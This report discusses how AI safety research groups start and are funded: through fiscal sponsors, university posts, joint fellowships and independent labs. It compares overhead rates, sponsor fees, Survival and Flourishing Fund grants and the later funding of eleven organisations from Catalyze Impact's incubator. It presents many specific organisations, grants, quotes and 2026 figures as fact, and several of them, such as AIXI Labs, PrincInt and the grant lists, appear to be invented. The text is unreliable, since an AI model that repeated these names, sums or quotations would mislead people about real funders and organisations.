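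A healthy sponsor can also stop hosting projects. Propel Nonprofits announced in its *Programmatic Update* that it would end fiscal sponsorship on 31 March 2026 to concentrate on lending, consulting and training. It gave projects about a year to find a new sponsor, set up their own charity or finish their work. NumFOCUS, a charity that hosts scientific software projects, says in *Project Support* that it has stopped considering new applications while it updates its financial and administrative systems. A group that suddenly needs a new sponsor can't assume that the obvious one will be accepting applications.

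Rising demand may explain some of these difficulties. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise* describes a survey in which 71 per cent of American sponsors said demand had grown during the pandemic, and many had difficulties as they grew. A group's departure can also strain a sponsor, even when it is expected. Rethink Priorities listed the coming exit of IAPS and changing American compliance rules among the extra demands on its operations in 2025.

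A project may lose its grants if its sponsor becomes insolvent. Under Model A, the sponsor holds the grants in its own bank accounts, often at the same bank as other projects' grants. It must use them for the purpose the donor chose, but if it has already spent them on its own salaries, the project may recover very little. A founder can check for warning signs in the sponsor's audited financial statements, which show how much money donors have restricted to particular purposes. If the sponsor has much less than that in cash and investments, it may be paying its current bills with its projects' money.

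Most of PrincInt's confirmed grants came from Coefficient Giving, which also funds Wyeth. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding this kind of research, AIXI Labs could lose some of its own funding just as its sponsor had to cut staff. AIXI Labs is better placed than a group with only one donor because it also has money from the UK government and AISTOF.

### Do sponsored groups start faster or last longer?

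Sponsorship probably saves time at the start, since the sponsor is already operating. NYLPI's *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020), a guide from a New York legal charity, says short-term projects can start more quickly and cheaply this way. The waiting times at Tides Center and for SPARC's application support this, although each comes from a single organisation.

Sponsored AI safety groups say much the same. Apollo Research's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, says Rethink Priorities let it launch "far more quickly" than it could have alone. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch, which studies trends in AI, says Rethink Priorities saved his staff hundreds of hours. In Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, the coordinator of AISafety.info says Ashgro made the project possible by handling bureaucracy and helping it pay people around the world.

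The strongest claim comes from Consultants for Impact, a careers network for business consultants. Its chief executive, Sarah Pomeranz, attributes nearly 90 per cent of its impact over a year to her being able to work full-time on its main activities and the team being able to grow. She says Rethink Priorities' sponsorship made both possible. But without Rethink Priorities she might have gone to another sponsor, perhaps at a lower fee, so her estimate is better evidence for the value of sponsorship in general than for the value of Rethink Priorities in particular.

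Evidence that sponsored groups last longer is even weaker. Apollo, Epoch and ERA all outgrew Rethink Priorities' sponsorship and became independent, which is encouraging. But sponsors prefer projects that already have money, and those projects are more likely to survive with or without a sponsor.

Rethink Priorities could use records it already has to test how much its sponsorship helps. It could compare the groups it accepted with those that had funding and asked for sponsorship but didn't get it. For each group, it would check when the group first paid an employee and when it stopped operating, if it has. With only 15 sponsored projects, the comparison could detect only a very large difference in survival. A difference in starting times might be easier to detect, since a sponsor that saves six months should save them for nearly every group. In late 2025 Rethink Priorities was developing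 a system to track the later effects of its work, and it planned to present results in 2026.

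## How does a new research lab start, inside a university or outside one?

The founders of AIXI Labs already had a research plan and jobs to fill when they published *Announcing AIXI Labs*, so they mainly needed somebody to hold their money and handle the paperwork. A researcher with only a good idea still has to decide where to pursue it. She can become a professor and build a group at a university, take a post that an intermediary shares with a research institute, or start an independent lab and keep working with academics. The choice affects whom she can hire, who can stop her project and how much of each grant she can spend on research.

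### Building a group as a professor

A department often takes most of an academic year to advertise and fill a professorship. The new professor then applies for outside money. If she wins a grant, the university signs the agreement, receives the money and employs the people she wants to hire. She supervises her postdocs and usually has a strong say in which PhD students the department admits to work with her. She sets her own research agenda, but must spend each grant on the purpose the funder chose.

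Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell got outside money this way. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $170,000 to Cornell for the lab's general support, including a $40,000 advance. The whole sum came from the three Recommenders in SFF's Fairness Track, with nothing from the nine in the other tracks. The money might pay one postdoc for about two years, which is useful to a professor whose university already pays her salary but would not keep an independent lab going for long.

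Some universities hold an internal competition before a funder sees any application. According to the University of Southern California's *(CLOSED) Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) S-Process Grant*, a notice for its researchers, the university would send SFF only one application in 2025, and a faculty member had to lead it. Internal applications closed on 28 March, five weeks before SFF's deadline. The limit may have been the university's rule rather than SFF's, since SFF's 2026 list includes two grants to the University of California, Berkeley.

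A university can also host a group without holding its money. Charles University in Prague has hosted Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), which studies systems made up of people and AIs. Its co-founder and principal investigator is Jan Kulveit, a physicist who previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*. *Natural and artificial intelligence*, from the university's Center for Theoretical Study, describes a research theme that Kulveit coordinates. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, is one of the theme's six contributors.

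SFF's grants for ACS go to Epistea, the charity that once received money for PIBBSS, so they don't pass through the university's accounts. ACS can therefore offer terms that a university pay scale might not allow. It has advertised contracts of one to two years in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, at $80,000 to $300,000 a year.

The table shows who received the money for several university groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's last two rounds. Matching pledges depend on other donors giving too.

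| Group | Year | Recommended | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angelina Wang's lab, Cornell | 2025 | $170,000 | Cornell University |
| Toronto NLP Group for AI Safety | 2025 | $50,000, plus up to $51,000 in matching | University of Toronto |
| ACS | 2025 | $400,000, plus up to $306,000 in matching | Epistea |
| ACS | 2026 | $1,352,000, plus up to $228,000 in matching | Epistea US |
| LIL Lab, Cornell | 2026 | $460,000 | Cornell University |
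| Civic Machines Lab, Munich | 2026 | $170,000 | Technical University of Munich |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, Chicago | 2026 | $329,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative |

All of these grants are for general support, so the groups can change their plans without asking SFF. Many funders pay for a particular project instead. The AI Safety Fund, for example, chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum. One, at the University of Toronto, examines whether punishing bad behaviour helps to regulate groups of AI agents. If the researchers found a better question halfway through, they would probably need the fund's permission to switch.

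A university group can also run for years without enough money to grow. Florian Mai's mAI alignment lab at the University of Bonn studies how AI systems could break a task into parts small enough for people to check. It has no open positions but invites other researchers to collaborate.

### How much of $500,000 reaches the research

Universities charge grants for indirect costs, such as buildings, libraries and accountants, that a project uses but doesn't buy for itself. They usually set the charge as a percentage of direct costs, which include salaries, travel and computing. A 50 per cent rate therefore takes a third of the grant, not half. If a professor spends an amount D on research, the university adds 0.5 × D, and the two must come to $500,000:

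- D + 0.5 × D = $500,000
- D = $500,000 ÷ 1.5 = about $333,000

A fiscal sponsor normally charges a percentage of the whole grant. A 7 per cent fee on a $500,000 grant is $35,000, which leaves $465,000 for the lab.

American universities negotiate their overhead rates with the federal government, and some rates are well above 50 per cent. When the National Institutes of Health tried to limit its own overhead payments to 15 per cent in February 2025, it gave Harvard's rate as 69 per cent. Private funders often refuse to pay so much. Foresight Institute's Secure AI Grant, which gives away $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, covers overhead only up to 10 per cent of direct research costs.

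| Host and charge | Left for direct costs | Kept by the host |
|---|---|---|
| University, 69% of direct costs | $296,000 | $204,000 |
| University, 50% of direct costs | $333,000 | $167,000 |
| Sponsor, 14% of income | $430,000 | $70,000 |
| University, 10% of direct costs | $455,000 | $45,000 |
| Sponsor, 7% of income | $465,000 | $35,000 |

A university that accepts Foresight's limit is therefore cheaper than Rethink Priorities, whose fees for new projects start at 14 per cent. But the university still has to pay for its buildings. At its normal 50 per cent rate, it would charge $227,000 on direct costs of $455,000. Foresight would pay $45,000 of that, and the university would have to find the other $182,000 or turn the grant down. Some universities evidently accept such grants, since Foresight's grantees include researchers at the University of Minnesota, ETH Zurich and Oxford.

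The actual charge also depends on what the professor buys. American universities generally don't apply the federal rate to expensive equipment or students' tuition. If the group spent $100,000 of the $500,000 on its own servers, a 50 per cent rate would leave about $367,000 for direct costs instead of $333,000. Universities often apply the full rate to the same computing power rented online.

Donations are another exception. Many universities take little or no overhead from a gift, because the donor asks for no particular result. SFF's grants for general support may count as gifts. In 2025 it gave $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative through the trust that handles donations to Oxford. If Cornell treated Wang's $170,000 as a gift, her lab might have kept all of it. With overhead at 50 per cent of direct costs, it would have kept about $113,000.

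The table compares the charges but not what a group gets for them. A sponsored group has $132,000 more to spend than a university group at the 50 per cent rate, but it has to rent an office. If it has five people and each desk costs $800 a month, the office would cost $48,000 a year. If a department also paid one PhD student $50,000 a year for teaching and she did her research with the group, the university group would be only $34,000 worse off, and it would still have the university's library, seminars and lawyers.

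These figures are guesses, and they favour a group that uses what a university offers. A 50 per cent charge is poor value for two people who spend most of their grant on rented computing, because they need only two desks and may have no students.

### A post shared with an institute

Someone who has just finished a PhD usually can't apply for $500,000 as a principal investigator, but can apply for a post that someone else has set up. The Fields Institute and PrincInt jointly run two-year postdoctoral fellowships in mathematics for AI safety at the institute's Centre for Mathematical AI in Toronto. Applicants need a PhD in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience. Selection began in February 2026 and was to continue until Fields had filled every post.

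Fields and PrincInt chose the general subject, the mathematics of interpretability. The postdoc can interpret it broadly and chooses a problem within it. She might calculate how a very wide neural network learns using mean field theory, a method from physics that replaces many small interactions with their average effect. Or she might study data attribution, which traces a model's answer back to the training examples that influenced it most. Her mentors can come from PrincInt's network, mathematics, or two other Toronto institutes, Schwartz Reisman and Vector.

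The posts carry the Fields name, so Fields is probably the employer. It isn't clear how much PrincInt pays, who has the final say over appointments or how many people have started. The posts also depend on funding for the programme, so a candidate should ask whether the money for the second year is already in place before turning down another job.

The pay, C$70,000 to C$90,000 a year, is good by local standards. The Fields Institute's *Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists an ordinary stipend of $35,000 for six months from July 2026, or $70,000 a year. The joint post pays up to $20,000 a year more and lasts four times as long. Its nearest rival may be the Data Sciences Institute's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship* at the University of Toronto, which has offered C$85,000 plus benefits to scientists who want to use AI in their own fields.

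Fields postdocs may lack computing power. Vector Institute's *Vector Distinguished Postdoctoral Fellowships* offers Vector's own postdocs powerful computers and help from AI engineers. Fields promises its postdocs mentors from Vector but doesn't mention access to those computers. This makes little difference to a postdoc proving theorems, though she may later want to test one on a large model.

PrincInt gets an experienced host from the arrangement. *Introducing the Fields Centre for Mathematical AI*, an interview published by the Fields Institute, cites the institute's decades of bringing research communities together to explain why it was the right home for the centre. The interview also argues that mathematics lets researchers move from "it works" to "we understand why it works". PrincInt makes a similar argument for a science of AI.

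Their aims only partly overlap. Three of the centre's four research themes concern tools for mathematicians, such as software that helps them reason or turns their papers into proofs a computer can check. The fourth covers both the study of AI and its "advancement". A postdoc who worries about how fast AI is improving may work alongside people trying to make it better at mathematics. She would have good colleagues to learn from, but little power to change the centre's priorities.

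A postdoc on a two-year contract has no PhD students of her own and must look for her next job well before the contract ends. The post leads to a new lab only if she later becomes a professor or raises money to start a lab, and it is too early to know whether anyone in these posts will do either.

### How an affiliate founded Simplex

Simplex grew out of the computational mechanics research that Adam Shai, a former neuroscientist, did as a PIBBSS affiliate. The best-known result was a 2024 paper by Shai and four colleagues, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on symbols from a simple random process with several hidden states. An ideal observer who saw only the symbols would give each state a probability and update it after every symbol. The researchers found that they could read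 these probabilities from the network's internal activity with a linear formula, although they had trained it only to predict the next symbol.

The example was small and artificial, so it didn't show that large language models work the same way, but it gave Shai something specific to raise money with. PIBBSS reported that the work was 2024's most upvoted research post on two forums that many AI safety researchers read. Shai was raising money on Manifund to build a research team for Simplex. He said in a comment there that SFF had already committed $30,000 in advance grants but would not make its main decision until the end of September.

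Simplex now has much more funding. SFF's 2026 list includes $250,000 and $397,000 for it, apparently from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz respectively. The total of $647,000 might pay four people for a year and leave some for computing. Epistea receives the money for Simplex, as it does for ACS. PIBBSS had already listed Simplex as an employer of its alumni, though it may only have meant Shai.

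Shai does not need a department's approval to hire someone or change the research plan. He has also kept some useful parts of academic life. One of his co-authors on the 2024 paper, Sarah Marzen, is a physics professor in California, and the team submitted it to NeurIPS. But Simplex can't award degrees, and everyone there can lose their salary when a grant ends.

Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS also co-wrote the paper. Few incubators contribute so directly to a founder's research. His involvement makes PIBBSS's claim to have helped Simplex more convincing, but it also means PIBBSS isn't a neutral judge of the result.

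### Has PrincInt incubated a lab inside a university?

PIBBSS says it incubates research organisations, but Simplex is the only one it names in its funding request. PrincInt doesn't appear to have named any academic lab it incubated, so there is no list of what such labs received.

The nearest case to a new university lab is that of Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics who was a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. He used geometry to study why neural networks often work well on examples they have never seen. PIBBSS reported that he planned to direct his students towards developmental interpretability, which Timaeus works on. If he did, PIBBSS helped create a university safety group for the cost of one fellowship, because he and his students already had positions and salaries. It is unclear whether the group exists.

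PrincInt also provides a legal home for newer projects. In SFF's 2026 round, it received $170,000 for The Alignment Journal, and $20,000 plus up to $159,000 in matching funds for Iliad, its partner in teaching alignment. If the journal becomes respectable, it could especially help university researchers, whose careers depend on publishing.

### Choosing between the routes

The table compares the usual terms. Individual groups vary, and ACS combines a university's company with an independent lab's money.

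| | Professor's group | Joint post at Fields | Independent lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires | The university, on the professor's advice | Probably Fields, with PrincInt | The founders, often through a sponsor |
| Who supervises | The professor | Mentors from several institutes | The founders |
| Who owns the agenda | The professor | Fields and PrincInt choose the subject, and the postdoc chooses the problem | The founders |
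| Students | PhD students | None of the postdoc's own | Fellows and visitors |
| Job security | Possibly tenure | Two years, if funding continues | As long as grants last |
| Publication | Needed for promotion | Needed for the next post | Optional, but helps with funding |
| Computing | Shared university machines, or grants | Not specified | Whatever the grants cover |
| Pay | University scale | C$70,000–90,000 | £120,000–160,000 at AIXI Labs |
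| Time to start | A year or more | Several months | Weeks, with money and a sponsor |
| Changing direction | Easy with tenure, harder within a project grant | Possible within the subject | Easy, if donors agree |

Tenure is the strongest reason to choose a university. A tenured professor can spend five years on an idea that no donor likes and still draw a salary, while an independent founder may have to defend the same idea to donors every year. But a new assistant professor must first publish enough to satisfy colleagues who may not care about AI safety, so she may postpone her riskiest idea for six years. Someone who expects dangerous AI within that time has a good reason not to wait.

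Access to students is as important a reason to start a lab inside a university as security. Liokumovich's plan would have been hard to carry out from outside, because mathematicians who leave a university usually leave their PhD students too. An independent lab can pay for research assistance, but only a university can award the degree a PhD student wants.

Researchers who leave universities often want to escape the pace and habits of university research. Shai, who came from an academic PhD, called PIBBSS "probably my best research experience so far". PIBBSS chose to publish this quote, which describes his time as an affiliate rather than running a lab. Still, he founded Simplex when he could have returned to neuroscience.

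ACS makes a case for combining the two. It tells applicants that they will have interesting questions, a lot of flexibility and freedom to express their views publicly. It also publishes papers that ordinary academics can recognise as research, so its staff can fall back on an academic job. ACS acknowledges that staff travel a lot, that they have no manager to tell them what to do, and that some of the research gives little sign of whether they are right.

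An independent group may have to wait for the same funders as a professor, so it isn't always faster. Applications for SFF's 2026 round closed in April, and SFF planned to announce its decisions from the autumn. Foresight aims to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline, but an applicant who has just missed one could wait nearly five months. SFF also gives advances, which it calls Speculation Grants. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, more than 95 per cent of the applications that SFF evaluated in earlier rounds had received one. Independent groups benefit most from advances, because a founder without a salary may need the money to pay the rent.

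### Catalyze Impact's eleven organisations

Incubators try to make the independent route easier for people who don't yet have Shai's results. Catalyze Impact ran a pilot programme in London in the winter of 2024–25 that gave founders mentors, an office and introductions to a network of seed donors, and let them set up either a charity or a company. In March 2025 Catalyze introduced eleven organisations that had taken part. SFF recommended $74,000 for Catalyze itself later that year.

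The table shows what the founders wanted to do, how much money they were seeking in March 2025, and the later funding that SFF's lists confirm.

| Organisation | Plan | Money sought | Confirmed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| TamperSec | Hardware that detects tampering with AI chips | Up to $1.5 million, plus $500,000 for a pilot | $598,000 from SFF in 2026 |
| Live Theory | Research tools that adapt to their context | $100,000–500,000 | $58,000 from SFF in 2025, plus up to $70,000 in matching |
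| Luthien | Controls for AI systems that may work against their users | $500,000 | None; it already had a seed grant from AISTOF |
| Wiser Human | Tests of safeguards on AI agents | $400,000 | None |
| Jacques Thibodeau's unnamed company | Automation of safety research | $400,000 | None |
| Netholabs | Models of mouse brains, as a step towards emulating whole brains | Investment, amount not given | None |
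| More Light | Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | About $700,000 | None |
| Lyra Research | Automation of safety research | $100,000 | None |
| Anchor Research | Tests of AI agents that run for days or weeks | $50,000–200,000 | None |
| Aintelope | Safety mechanisms modelled on biology | $475,000 | None |
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for employees of AI companies | $264,000 | None |

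By early October 2026, SFF's lists confirmed new money for two of the eleven, and only TamperSec had a 2026 grant. Including Luthien's earlier seed grant, three had a named funder. The lists are evidence of recent activity only for TamperSec. No merger or closure is certain, but the other ten can't be assumed to be still running. They haven't necessarily failed either, because a company can run on investment, a charity can have private donors, and either may never have applied to SFF.

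Organisations also change their names. Epistea, the charity that received Live Theory's grant in 2025, was due to receive $16,000 in 2026 for a project called Groundless Alignment. Live Theory and Groundless Alignment may be the same group, but sharing a charity is weak evidence, since Epistea hosts several projects. Thibodeau's company and Lyra had similar plans in March 2025. If they had merged under a new name, anyone searching for the old names would wrongly conclude that both had disappeared.

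Catalyze could settle most of this by asking the founders whether they were still working, who was paying them and what they had produced. Seven of the eleven organisations listed a single founder, so there would be few people to contact. An annual table that included closures would be more useful to donors than a list of successes.

### What survival shows about research

An organisation that still exists after 18 months has founders who want to continue and some way to pay its bills. This is useful to know because a lab that closes after six months is unlikely to finish a two-year project, and a donor who funds an incubator wants some of its groups to last.

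But a non-profit lab's survival depends on its donors rather than on the people who use its research. If donors find it hard to judge speculative work, as Ryan Kidd admitted he did when he funded PIBBSS, a weak lab with a persuasive founder can outlast a good one. Labs that need less money also survive more easily. Anchor wanted as little as $50,000 and More Light about $700,000, so the same donation would keep Anchor running much longer.

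It has also become easier for new labs to survive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main round in 2026, compared with $34.92 million from the whole 2025 round. The growth in funding may have helped Catalyze's organisations and Manifund's early grantees survive. Moskovitz's money partly explains SFF's increase. He also provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, so a lab with grants from both funders may have fewer independent supporters than it seems.

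Catalyze can't take all the credit for TamperSec, the clearest survivor, either. Jonathan Happel had been working on TamperSec full-time since September 2024, and he already had support from a start-up programme, another training organisation and SFF before Catalyze introduced it. Catalyze may have helped him, but TamperSec could well have reached 2026 without that help.

A lab can close without having failed. Timaeus will stop being a separate organisation when it merges into Resolution, but its staff will have far more money for the same kind of research. A founder who tests an idea, finds that it doesn't work and publishes the result has done something useful, and returning the remaining money would be better than looking for another reason to keep the lab open.

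The founders' own plans are a better test. TamperSec hoped to have a product ready for sale in 2025. Aintelope planned two or three papers by the end of that year, and AI Leadership Collective planned a first cohort of 25 fellows within six months. Lyra wanted to reproduce a complex recent paper within three months without seeing its original code. An outsider could check each of these targets. Founders can set themselves easy ones, but a donor can still learn something from a missed target that they couldn't learn from a working website.

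A funder could judge the research itself by paying three specialists to examine the best piece of work from each of the eleven organisations, mixed with eleven pieces from founders who applied to Catalyze and didn't get a place. The specialists wouldn't be told which was which. They would look for errors and try to repeat a result where they could. Hardware would need a different test, such as paying engineers to break into TamperSec's box, which Happel already planned to do. At two days for each of the 22 pieces, the reading would take each specialist about nine working weeks. Because expert time is scarce, a funder might start with the few groups asking for the most money.
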